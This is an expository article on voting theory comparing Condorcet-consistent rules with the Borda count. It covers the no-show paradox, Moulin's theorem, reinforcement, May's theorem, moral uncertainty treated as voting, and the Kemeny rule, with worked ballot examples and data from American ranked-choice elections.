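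Changing the points for the three places would not make A win unless a second place earned more than a first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains. Both A and B come last on 11 ballots, but A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places. If a first place earns f points and a second place s, B finishes ahead by 8 × (f − s). With more candidates, the Condorcet winner can finish even lower. Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that, for any number of candidates, some set of ballots puts all but one of the Condorcet winner's rivals ahead of it under every system that gives more points for higher places.

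### Changing the ballots

| Change to the original ballots | A against B | Borda points for A | Borda points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 to 40 | 101 | 109 |
| One voter goes from A, B, C to B, A, C | 40 to 41 | 100 | 110 |
| Five voters go from B, A, C to A, B, C | 46 to 35 | 106 | 104 |
| Ten voters go from B, C, A to B, A, C | 41 to 40 | 111 | 109 |

If a single voter switches A and B, B becomes the Condorcet winner. That switch moves A's and B's Borda totals by one point each. Overturning the Borda result would take five voters making the same kind of switch.

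In the last row, ten voters swap A and C but keep B first. A still beats B by 41 votes to 40, but the Borda winner changes from B to A. If C dropped out, the Borda count would be the same as the vote between A and B, which A would win.

### Medians and averages of gains

Suppose each voter would gain some amount of well-being if A won instead of B, with a negative gain for those who prefer B. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato 2014) uses these gains to connect majorities with total well-being. More than half the voters prefer A if the median gain is positive, and A produces more total well-being than B if the average gain is positive.

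The last column of the 81-ballot table lists each voter's gain, with Borda points standing in for well-being. The gain is −2 for ten voters, −1 for thirty, +1 for forty and +2 for one. In ascending order, the 41st gain is +1, so the median favours A. The gains sum to −8, so the average is about −0.1 and favours B. If one voter with a gain of +1 switches A and B, the median drops to −1, because no voter has a gain between +1 and −1. The average only falls from −8/81 to −10/81.

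B wins the Borda count because of the ten voters who rank the candidates B, C, A. Since they put C between B and A, the count gives their preference for B over A twice the weight it gives that of a voter who ranks them B, A, C. Only one voter who prefers A to B puts C between them.

A ranking does not show how strong a preference is. Someone who ranks the candidates B, C, A may barely care who wins, while someone who ranks them B, A, C may dread A. Borda argued that the second candidate could lie anywhere between the other two, so there is no reason to place them nearer to one than to the other. Placing them halfway is a sensible guess when nothing else is known about the voter. If a voter's values for three candidates are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution, the middle value is on average halfway between the others. With four or more candidates, the average values are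 evenly spaced for a uniform distribution but not for a normal one.

In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan object that Borda's points are arbitrary and that the rule assumes the same ones for every voter. In Condorcet's example, B wins with any spacing of points that all voters share, but A can win if the spacing differs between voters. If the 29 voters who rank the candidates B, A, C cared only 70% as much about the choice between A and B as Borda's points imply, the net gain from choosing A over B would be +0.7, and A would give the higher total welfare.

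### When majorities and welfare agree

Pivato calls a set of gains "reasonable" if, for every pair of options, the median and the average gain have the same sign. Every majority vote then goes to the option with more total welfare. Totals cannot form a cycle, so the option with the highest total beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner.

For a single pair, the median and average gains must have the same sign if the average is larger in size than the standard deviation of the gains, since a median is never more than one standard deviation from the average. In Condorcet's example, the average is far too small to meet this condition, at 0.1 in size against a standard deviation of about 1.2.

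The condition can hold in a large population even when the options are close. Pivato assumes that each voter's values for the options are an independent random draw from one distribution. If the median and average gains in that distribution have the same sign for every pair of options, the chance that the actual voters' gains are reasonable approaches 100% as the population grows. The normal distribution meets this requirement because its median and average are equal. In Pivato's example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the chance is at least 97.5%.

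Adding voters does not by itself make the median and average agree, just as a larger crowd would not have corrected the median guess of the ox's weight. If 60% of people gain 1 from A and 40% lose 3, the median is +1 and the average is −0.6, and a larger electorate only makes this conflict more certain.

Pivato also considers voters whose best points vary along several dimensions, such as tax rates and spending. If dislike again grows with squared distance, total welfare is highest for the option closest to the average position. In a vote between two options, the line halfway between them separates their supporters. If every line that splits the voters in half passes through the average position, the option closer to the average always has more than half the voters on its side. Normal distributions have this property, as do distributions that look the same in every direction from the centre.

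The 64% theorem of Caplin and Nalebuff covers less symmetric cases. If voters' positions follow a log-concave distribution, any line through the average position leaves at least 1/e of the voters, about 37%, on each side. A rival to the option at the average can therefore win at most about 63% of the votes. A majority up to that size can still reject the option with the highest total welfare. In Condorcet's example, A's majority over B is 50.6%.

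### The case for majorities

A majority vote does not require anyone to measure or compare how strongly people feel. Pivato, who is trying to reconcile the two approaches, lists this among Condorcet's advantages. People asked about their welfare have a reason to exaggerate, and a choice that most voters oppose may be impossible to carry out. Majority voting also holds up well against strategic voting. If a group votes on the options in pairs until one is left, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences and votes strategically, the Condorcet winner still wins whatever the order of the votes.

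The Borda count gives voters an obvious way to cheat. Suppose nine of the 30 voters who rank the candidates A, B, C falsely put B last. B drops to 100 points and A wins with 101. If all 30 do this, and the 29 who rank the candidates B, A, C put A last in return, A gets 72 points, B 79 and C 92. C wins, although 59 of the 81 voters really like C least. In a direct vote between A and B, voters' opinions of C would not affect the result.

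### The case for counting intensity

Supporters of the Borda count reply that a majority vote throws away information. The economist Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to ignore such information, because it lets the group's ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, considers this too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to the strength of preferences. His modified condition also lets the result depend on how many other candidates each voter places between the two. Only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several others that nearly all common rules meet.

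Maskin's proof uses a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite groups by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the result too much. The modified condition does not single out the Borda rule by itself, since Gendler (2024) found in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* that other rules can meet it.

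The number of candidates in between is a crude measure of intensity, though, because it depends on who is running. If C withdrew, voters would feel the same about A and B, but the ten who rank the candidates B, C, A would have half as much influence on the gap between A's and B's scores.

In *Opinion Aggregation*, Barberà and Bossert (2021) show more precisely where the two rules differ. They split ballots into pairwise comparisons, which they call opinions, and ignore who holds them. The 81 ballots contain 243 opinions. Under both rules, an opinion that A is better than B cancels an opinion that B is better than A, so only net wins matter. After cancelling, 1 opinion remains for A over B, 39 for A over C and 57 for B over C.

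For the Borda count, Barberà and Bossert allow another kind of cancelling, in which a single opinion for A over C replaces one for A over B and one for B over C. This removes one win and one loss from B's record and leaves those of A and C unchanged. Here, it leaves 40 opinions for A over C, 56 for B over C and none between A and B. Another condition is, roughly, that extra wins must lift candidates who have no losses, which puts B above A. If the group's ranking must also be transitive (if it puts B above A and A above C, it must put B above C), the Borda count is the only rule that meets all the conditions.

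Majority rule follows from different conditions. The group must always reach a verdict on a pair, even if it is a tie. The verdict may depend only on opinions about that pair, and in the same way for every pair. The rule must also be responsive, so that an extra opinion in favour of one side breaks a tie.

So the choice depends on whether a group may exchange the one surplus vote between A and B for a vote about C. Someone who sees that surplus vote as the only direct evidence on A against B will refuse the exchange, but someone who thinks a win over C is worth as much as a win over A or B has no reason to refuse.

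The mathematician Donald Saari has a well-known argument for electing B instead of A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to Condorcet's ballots. Thirty of the ballots form a cycle, with ten each for A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Three more form a cycle in the opposite direction. Within each cycle every candidate comes first, second and last equally often, so Saari thinks these ballots should cancel out. The other 48 voters all rank C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki later proved that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can always ignore such cycles.

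But 20 of the 30 voters in the larger cycle prefer A to B. Calling their ballots a tie assumes that C's position matters to the choice between A and B, which the two sides dispute. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, concludes that neither side has arguments that must convince the other.

He finds the same disagreement even when there is a true ranking to discover. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to judge any pair correctly, the ranking most likely to be true is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which the Kemeny rule selects. But if voters are only slightly better than chance, the single candidate most likely to be the best is the Borda winner, which is B for Condorcet's 81 ballots.

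Nitzan and Nitzan try to settle the matter by comparing the loss under each rule when the two disagree on a pair. The loss under majority rule is the Borda leader's lead divided by the leader's points. The loss under the Borda count is the majority's margin divided by the number of voters in the majority. On Condorcet's ballots, electing A gives a loss of 8/109, or 7.3%, and electing B gives a loss of 1/41, or 2.4%, so the Borda count does better here. But they find that majority rule has the smaller average loss over the possible profiles.

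Awkwardly, the measure depends on how many points a last place earns. With Borda's original 3, 2 and 1, B has 190 points instead of 109, and the loss from electing A drops to 4.2%, although the Borda result is the same. Nitzan and Nitzan's method also rates plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate, above majority rule. Borda and Condorcet both rejected plurality voting.

### The 421 American elections

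Ranked-choice elections show how often the disagreement arises in practice. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) recounts 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023, from school boards to the US House of Representatives. A Condorcet winner existed in 419 of them, and in 228 one candidate had a majority of first-place votes.

They tested five versions of the Borda count, which differ in the points they assign and in how they handle voters who rank only some of the candidates.

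| Version | Points with six candidates | Unranked candidates | Missed the Condorcet winner | Missed the majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Share the leftover points | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Quadratic | 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 | Share the leftover points | 3.3% | 0% |
| Exponential | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | Share the leftover points | 2.6% | 0% |
| Untreated | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Get nothing | 4.8% | 1.3% |
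| Modified | One for the last candidate ranked, two for the next one up, and so on | Get nothing | 5.5% | 1.3% |

The percentages for majority winners amount to at most three elections. The rates for Condorcet winners look low partly because more than half the elections had a majority winner, whom the Borda count rarely misses. In the other 191 elections with a Condorcet winner, the five versions of the Borda count missed that candidate between 11 and 20 times.

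The clearest case was a 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives. Sarah Vance, a Republican, had 52% of the first places and would have beaten Louis Flora, an independent, by 5,001 votes to 4,393. Under the averaged version, Flora wins by 92.5 points. Most voters for another independent, Ginger Bryant, who ranked anyone else put Flora second, and most of Flora's voters who named a second choice chose Bryant. Bryant therefore corresponds to C in Condorcet's example, a weak candidate whom Flora beats by more than Vance does.

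In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, all five versions elect Crowley, although Richards would have beaten Crowley by about 1,100 votes out of 195,000.

The Borda count also corrected some misses by instant runoff, the rule used in these elections. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House and Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, it eliminated the Condorcet winner, whom all five Borda versions would have elected. However, Fox and Bruyns cite a miss rate of only 1.1% for instant runoff over a similar but not identical set of elections, lower than for any Borda version.

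These figures are weak evidence of what would happen if American cities adopted the Borda count, because voters filled in their ballots for a different rule. Under every version except the modified one, a losing candidate's supporters can sometimes make that candidate win by ranking fewer candidates. They could have done so in 12% to 47% of the elections, depending on the version.

Only two of the 421 elections had no Condorcet winner, so cycles, the usual worry about majority voting, were rare. Fox and Bruyns mention a rule of Black's that suits such data. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. But with four or more candidates, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one can give some voters a worse result than if they had not voted.

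## When an extra ballot hurts the voter who casts it

If a group takes the median of its members' reports and always uses the same convention for even numbers, a new report either leaves the result unchanged or moves it towards that report. Someone with single-peaked preferences therefore never loses by taking part. The same is true of voters under the Borda count. If one candidate leads another, a new ballot that ranks the leader higher adds at least as many points to the leader as to the other candidate, so it cannot put the other candidate ahead.

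A voting rule satisfies participation if no voter ever gets a worse result by casting a sincere ballot than by staying home. Political scientists call a violation the no-show paradox. No Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation when there are four or more candidates.

### Nineteen ballots

A Condorcet-consistent rule needs a way to choose when there is no Condorcet winner. Minimax, one of the best-known of these rules, compares each candidate's heaviest defeat in one-to-one votes and elects the candidate whose heaviest defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats and so always wins. *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) gives an example by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, with 19 voters and four candidates.

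| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, D, B, C |
| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |

The next table gives the one-to-one votes, first with everyone voting and then with three of the four voters in the last group staying home.

| Vote | All 19 voters | Three stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 9 | 7 to 9 |
| A against C | 6 to 13 | 6 to 10 |
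| A against D | 14 to 5 | 11 to 5 |
| B against C | 12 to 7 | 12 to 4 |
| B against D | 8 to 11 | 5 to 11 |
| C against D | 8 to 11 | 5 to 11 |

Every candidate loses at least one head-to-head vote in both columns, so there is no Condorcet winner. When all 19 vote, A's worst defeat is by 7 votes, B's by 3, C's by 5 and D's by 9, so minimax elects B. When the three stay at home, A's worst defeat is by 4 votes, B's by 6, C's by 8 and D's by 6, so minimax elects A. The three prefer A to B, so voting gives them a worse result than staying at home.

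Their ballots help A against B, but neither candidate's heaviest defeat is in that contest. A's heaviest defeat is against C, the three voters' favourite, and their ballots increase it by 3. B's heaviest defeat is against D, whom they rank last, and their ballots reduce it by 3. If the three vote one at a time, the first ballot produces a tie between A and B and the second makes B the sole winner, so one extra ballot is enough to hurt the voter who casts it.

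Under the Borda count, the same three voters gain by voting. If they stay home, D wins with 27 points, ahead of B with 26. If they vote, A wins with 30 points, ahead of B with 29, C with 28 and D with 27.

### Moulin's theorem

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates and enough voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that names a single winner, not just minimax, violates participation.

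W. D. Smith (2007) gives a short proof in *"Participation failure" is forced in Condorcet methods with at least 4 candidates*. The proof relies on one consequence of participation. If X wins and new voters who all rank X first join in, X must still win, because any other result would be worse for them.

The proof starts with 14 voters, of whom 6 rank the candidates A, D, B, C, 5 rank them D, B, C, A, and 3 rank them B, C, A, D. Adding voters who rank the supposed winner first makes another candidate the Condorcet winner, as the table shows.

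| Supposed winner | Voters added | New Condorcet winner | Closest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 who rank B, D, A, C | D | 11 to 10 against B |
| C | 9 who rank C, B, A, D | B | 12 to 11 against D |
| D | 3 who rank D, A, B, C | A | 9 to 8 against each rival |

In each row, participation requires the supposed winner to keep winning, but Condorcet consistency requires another candidate to win. So A must win among the 14 voters.

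Now 7 voters who rank the candidates in the order C, A, B, D join the 14. A won without these voters, and they like B and D less than A. If joining doesn't hurt them, the new winner must be A or C, but neither can win.

| Supposed winner | Voters added | New Condorcet winner | Closest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 who rank A, C, B, D | C | 15 to 14 against A and B |
| C | 6 who rank C, B, A, D | B | 14 to 13 against A and C |

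No candidate can win among the 21 voters, so no rule can meet both conditions. The proof also covers elections with more than four candidates if every voter ranks the extra candidates last. With a single voter, that voter's favourite wins, and it is one of the original four. Each later voter prefers any of the original four to any of the extra candidates, so under participation the extra candidates can never win.

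Smith's largest electorate has 29 voters, and Moulin's proof needed 25. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed that the exact threshold for the theorem is 12 voters. They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. With four candidates and at most 11 voters, the solver found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation.

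A committee of eleven could in principle use that rule, but it exists only as a table listing a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of majority margins. The rule picks a minimax winner in 99.8% of them. It also avoids electing a candidate whom most voters rank last, which minimax can do. In one of Felsenthal's examples, minimax elects a candidate whom 6 of the 11 voters rank last. Familiar rules violate participation with fewer voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters show that with four candidates, minimax does so from 7 voters, however the group breaks ties, and the Kemeny rule from 4.

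Allowing several winners helps only a little. With four candidates, Condorcet consistency and participation are compatible for up to 16 voters if voters judge a tied result by the winner they like best, and for up to 13 if they judge it by the winner they like least. Choosing by lottery leaves the limit at 11 if voting must never give a voter a worse lottery than abstaining would, under any way of valuing the candidates that fits the voter's ranking.

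### Three candidates

With three candidates, a Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy participation. Moulin proved that minimax does so if the group always breaks ties in the same fixed order. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, show that essentially no other Condorcet-consistent rule does. They consider rules that give the same result when every ballot is counted twice, and they let voters judge a tie by the winner they like best. Under these conditions, every Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation always chooses from among the minimax winners.

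This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the Kemeny rule and several others coincide with minimax when there are three candidates. But it excludes Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 3 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 1 ranks them B, C, A, and 4 rank them C, A, B. C beats A by 5 to 3 but only ties with B, so there is no Condorcet winner, and A wins the Borda count with 10 points to 9 for C and 5 for B. If a ninth voter ranks the candidates A, C, B, then C beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and wins instead of A, the new voter's favourite.

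### Joining two districts

Participation concerns one additional voter, whereas reinforcement requires that if two separate groups choose the same option, the two groups together choose it too. Scoring rules such as the Borda count, which give candidates points for their position on each ballot, satisfy reinforcement because the points add up. A candidate with the highest total in each of two groups also has the highest total in both combined.

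Condorcet-consistent rules fail even with three candidates. Brandt, Dong and Peters give an example with two districts.

| Ranking | First district | Second district | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first district A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 4 votes to 2. The ballots are symmetric among the three candidates, so suppose the rule picks A. (If it picks someone else, one can swap the names in the second district to match.) In the second district A is the Condorcet winner, so both districts elect A. But in the combined electorate C beats both A and B by 5 votes to 4.

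Majority margins add up across districts just as points do, but the sum includes the margins from cycles. C leads A by two votes in the first district, which is a cycle, and trails by one in the second, so C is ahead overall. Saari, who wants cycles to cancel out, would ignore the first district. The Borda count in effect does so, since all three candidates get 6 points there, and A wins overall with 11 points to C's 10.

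Peyton Young proved in 1975 that if a rule treats voters alike, treats candidates alike, and lets a large enough group outweigh any small one, it satisfies reinforcement only if it is a scoring rule. No scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent, so no rule can meet all these conditions and always elect the Condorcet winner. Brandt, Dong and Peters give an example with five voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so every scoring rule gives them equal points.

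They also found that the smallest number of voters for which reinforcement has to fail is 8 in general and 5 for rules that treat all voters equally and all candidates equally. With up to 7 voters, a version of minimax with a carefully chosen tie-break satisfies reinforcement.

### Turning a ballot upside down

Voters can also change their ballots instead of staying at home. Sanver and Zwicker (2006), in *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, consider a voter whose new ballot changes the winner from S to T. Strategy-proofness requires that the voter ranked S above T on the old ballot and T above S on the new one. This is too demanding, because with three or more possible winners only a dictatorship is strategy-proof when voters may have any preferences. One-way monotonicity is weaker and forbids only the opposite case, in which the voter moves S from below T to above T and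 the winner changes from S to T.

Minimax violates it. If one of the four C, A, B, D voters in the 19-voter election stays at home, minimax still elects B, whose heaviest defeat is by 4 votes, compared with 6 for A. Suppose one of the remaining three then reverses their ballot and votes D, B, A, C. A's heaviest defeat is now by 4 votes and B's by 6, so A wins. This voter prefers A to B, but gets A only by ranking B higher. A voter whose real ranking is D, B, A, C would do better by voting C, A, B, D, because B would then win instead of A.

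Under a scoring rule, an extra honest ballot never hurts the voter who casts it, although voters can still manipulate the result. On Condorcet's 81 ballots, A overtakes B once nine of the voters who rank the candidates A, B, C put B last, and if ties go to B, the ninth of them decides the election. That ballot is a successful lie if the voter's real ranking is A, B, C. If the real ranking is A, C, B, the same ballot is honest and A's victory is a fair response to it. The rule has to treat the ballot the same way in both cases, because it depends only on the rankings submitted.

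Sanver and Zwicker show that every manipulation of a one-way monotonic rule has an honest counterpart of this kind, and they regard such manipulations as something that comes with responding properly to voters. This also makes them wary of studies that rank rules by how often voters can manipulate them. For example, one rule declares every candidate with at least one first place a winner and breaks ties in a fixed order. With many voters, hardly anyone can manipulate it, because hardly any ballot changes the result.

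With four or more candidates and enough voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule violates one-way monotonicity. Every such rule even lets a voter sometimes gain by completely reversing an honest ballot. The proof uses an election with 702 voters, far more than Moulin's theorem needs. The failure is surprising because majority voting cannot be manipulated when every possible profile has a Condorcet winner, and the problem arises only when the rule is extended to profiles that have none. Instant runoff also violates one-way monotonicity.

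### May's theorem

Despite these results, Condorcet's principle and responsiveness are not simply opposed, since the best-known argument for majority voting rests on responsiveness. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May considered votes between two options, with abstention allowed. He required a rule to treat all voters alike and both options alike, and to be positively responsive, meaning that if an option is tied or winning, a change of ballot in its favour makes it the sole winner. Only majority rule meets these conditions.

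The proof starts with equal votes for both options. Swapping their names then changes only who cast which ballot, so the result must be a tie. If someone who abstained now votes for X, positive responsiveness makes X the sole winner, and further votes for X keep it the sole winner. Every majority for X can be reached from a tie by adding votes for X.

With three or more options, positive responsiveness no longer singles out majority rule. The Borda count also satisfies it, since raising a winner on any ballot gives it more points. In *Positively Responsive Collective Choice Rules and Majority Rule*, Sean Horan, Martin Osborne and Remzi Sanver (2019) therefore add a condition due to John Nash. If some options drop out and at least one winner remains, the rule must choose exactly the remaining winners. The Borda count violates this condition on Condorcet's 81 ballots, where B wins but would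 lose to A if C dropped out.

They use this condition to prove that if every profile under consideration has a Condorcet winner, only the rule that elects it qualifies. Suppose W is the Condorcet winner but the rule chooses X. If every option except W and X dropped out, the rule would still have to choose X. But by May's theorem, a choice between two options must follow the majority, which prefers W.

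They also show that no rule meets all the conditions on any range of profiles more than slightly larger than this one. Nash's condition is the hard one to meet, because in a cycle any option the rule chooses would lose a vote against some other option.

Positive responsiveness is compatible with Condorcet's principle. Brandt, Dong and Peters describe a version of minimax called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the tied candidates' second-worst results, then their third-worst, and so on. With any number of candidates, moving a leximin winner up one place on a ballot improves one of its results and leaves the others unchanged, while no rival's results improve, so it becomes the sole winner. With three candidates, leximin also satisfies participation if voters judge ties by their favourite winner. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) use a weaker form of responsiveness to argue for minimax itself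 in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*.

With four or more candidates, leximin always responds correctly when a voter raises the winner and changes nothing else. It can go wrong when someone adds a whole ballot, because a ballot affects every pair of candidates at once, and some of those pairs matter more to the result than the pair the voter cares about.

### Moral theories as voters

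The philosopher William MacAskill made participation central to a different problem in *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016). Suppose someone has to act without knowing which moral theory is true, and the theories only rank the options. There is no common scale for comparing how much is at stake under each theory. MacAskill treats the theories as voters and weights each one by how likely the person thinks it is to be true.

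MacAskill argues that becoming more confident in a theory should not make the verdict worse according to that theory. This is participation with credence in place of ballots, so Moulin's theorem counts against every Condorcet-consistent rule. The 12-voter threshold doesn't help, because a person can divide their credence as finely as they like. In the 19-voter example, the ranking C, A, B, D has one vote in 16 before the three voters arrive and four in 19 afterwards. If someone's credence in a theory with that ranking rose from 6% to 21%, while the other theories kept their relative weights, minimax would switch their choice from A to B, although the theory ranks A above B. MacAskill recommends a Borda count weighted by credence.

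Christian Tarsney replied in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019) with two objections to the Borda count. The first is that its points give theories a numerical scale that they do not have. The second is that the result depends on how one divides the options, because splitting one option into two nearly identical ones changes how many options rank below others. MacAskill deals with the second problem by measuring how much of the space of possible actions each option takes up. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant details of the situation from affecting the verdict.

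Tarsney prefers a Condorcet-consistent rule that permits every option in the "uncovered set". When there are no ties, an option is covered if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. He argues that this rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection. It does so in the 19-voter example, where it permits A, B and D at the lower credence and replaces B with C, the theory's favourite, at the higher one.

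But the objection can apply even with three options. Suppose a person has 40% credence in a theory that ranks the options A, B, C, 20% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle, so all three options are permitted. Then the person comes to have 25% credence in a new theory that ranks the options B, A, C, and the other credences shrink proportionally, to 30%, 15% and 30%. A now beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 55 to 45, so only A is permitted. Gaining credence in a theory that ranks B first has made B impermissible.

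Tarsney's side can answer that adding the new theory also rules out C, the option that theory ranks lowest. Whether the result is worse by the theory's own ranking depends on how one compares a set of permitted options with a single one. Similarly, whether a voting rule satisfies participation when elections are tied depends on whether voters judge a tie by its best or its worst winner. MacAskill's objection has to rest on the idea that evidence for a theory should not count against what the theory recommends. It cannot rest on incentives, since theories do not choose whether to vote.

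### How often it happens

If there is a Condorcet winner both with and without a particular ballot, that ballot cannot hurt the person who casts it. Suppose the winner is A without the ballot and B with it. A beat B before, and B beats A afterwards, so the ballot must rank B above A. The no-show paradox can therefore occur only if at least one of the two elections has no Condorcet winner. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, counted how often this happens in four collections of elections.

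| Collection | Elections | Average voters | Average candidates | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefLib, political elections | 364 | 44,578 | 8.9 | 1 (0.3%) |
| Otis, political elections | 458 | 74,840 | 6.1 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Stable Voting, online polls | 974 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 205 (21%) |
| CIVS, online polls | 22,477 | 26.7 | 9.8 | 6,050 (27%) |

These are upper limits for elections in which everyone has already voted, because the paradox requires more than a missing Condorcet winner. The result also has to be close, and the voters who could change it need to have the right preferences. In a survey of 306 published sets of election data, minimax and its close relatives never violated participation. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel simulated elections in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* (2021). With four candidates, the paradox occurred in fewer than 4% of elections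 under every model of voters' preferences and every rule they tried, except Copeland's, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats. The paradox became much more common with more candidates.

Defenders of Condorcet rules conclude that the paradox is a minor drawback worth accepting in public elections. *Minimal voting paradoxes* argues that many voting paradoxes arise only in rather contrived circumstances. The Borda count's failures look more frequent. In Fox and Bruyns's recount of American elections, even the best version of the Borda count failed to elect an existing Condorcet winner far more often than elections lacked one.

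Instant runoff, the main rival in practice, also violates participation. In Alaska's 2022 special election, it eliminated Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. If enough of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. A Condorcet-consistent rule would have elected Begich whether or not those voters took part.

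The argument from rarity is weaker for small groups, where about a quarter of the online polls had no Condorcet winner. It doesn't help with moral uncertainty, since nobody has comparable data on how people spread their credence over moral theories. Some people also object to the paradox however rare it is. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a method of allocating seats in parliament under which additional votes could cost a party a seat. The court rejected the defence that voters could hardly predict when this would happen.

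## Two median rules for rankings

The results against Condorcet-consistent rules look different when a group wants to rank all the candidates, not just choose a winner. The group then needs a median or average ranking, but rankings cannot be added up or put in ascending order. The mathematician William Zwicker avoids this problem by representing each ranking as a point in space.

### Rankings as points

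Zwicker's *The Role of the Mean and of the Median in Social Choice Theory* describes many voting rules as one procedure. Each rule assigns a point to every possible ballot and every outcome, finds the average position of the ballots cast, and chooses the outcome whose point is closest to that average. The rules differ only in where they place the points.

For the Borda count with three candidates, a ballot's coordinates are the points it gives to A, B and C. The ranking A, B, C is at (2, 1, 0) and C, A, B is at (1, 0, 2). The six rankings are the corners of a regular hexagon, and neighbouring corners differ by one swap of adjacent candidates. Averaging the ballots' coordinates gives each candidate's average Borda score, and the corner nearest to that average is the ranking that orders the candidates by those scores.

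Approval voting, in which voters tick as many candidates as they like, can also be described this way. A ballot has a 1 for each ticked candidate and a 0 for the others, so the average ballot gives the share of voters who ticked each candidate. With three candidates, if "A wins" is the point (1, 0, 0), "B wins" is (0, 1, 0) and "C wins" is (0, 0, 1), the outcome nearest the average is a win for the candidate with the largest share.

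Choosing the outcome closest to the average is the same as minimizing the sum of squared distances to the ballots, because that sum equals the number of ballots times the squared distance to the average, plus a constant. Lahaie and Shah (2014) point out in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting* that minimax and Copeland's rule cannot be defined this way. Sums of squares add up across groups, so every rule that minimizes such a sum satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings, but minimax and Copeland's rule do not.

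### The Kemeny rule

John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959. It picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots. Each pair of candidates that a voter ranks in the opposite order counts as one disagreement.

Suppose 5 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 4 rank them B, C, A, and 2 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5, so the majorities form a cycle.

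| Ranking | Disagreements on A and B | On B and C | On A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which overrules only the narrowest majority. The Borda count puts B first, with 13 points to 12 for A and 8 for C.

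If there is a Condorcet winner, the Kemeny rule puts it first. In any ranking that places it lower, moving it to the top reduces the number of disagreements, since a majority prefers it to each candidate it passes.

### A median by one distance, an average by another

The Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance to the ballots, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on which they disagree. Many writers therefore call it a median. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, shows that it is also an average in the sense of the three-step procedure.

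The points now come from three questions: is A above B, is B above C, and is C above A? With +1 for yes and −1 for no, each ranking is a corner of a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners are rankings. The other two, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything, are the two cycles.

The average of the 11 ballots is (3/11, 7/11, 1/11). The nearest corner of the cube, at a squared distance of 1.49, is the "yes" cycle, which is not a ranking. The nearest ranking is A, B, C at 1.85, followed by B, C, A at 2.58, so the procedure gives A, B, C, which is the Kemeny ranking.

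The two descriptions agree because of how the cube is built. Two rankings that disagree on d pairs have coordinates that differ by 2 in d places, so their squared straight-line distance is 4d. The sum of squared distances is therefore always four times the number of disagreements, and the same ranking minimizes both. (Kemeny also suggested squaring the numbers of disagreements themselves, which gives a different rule.)

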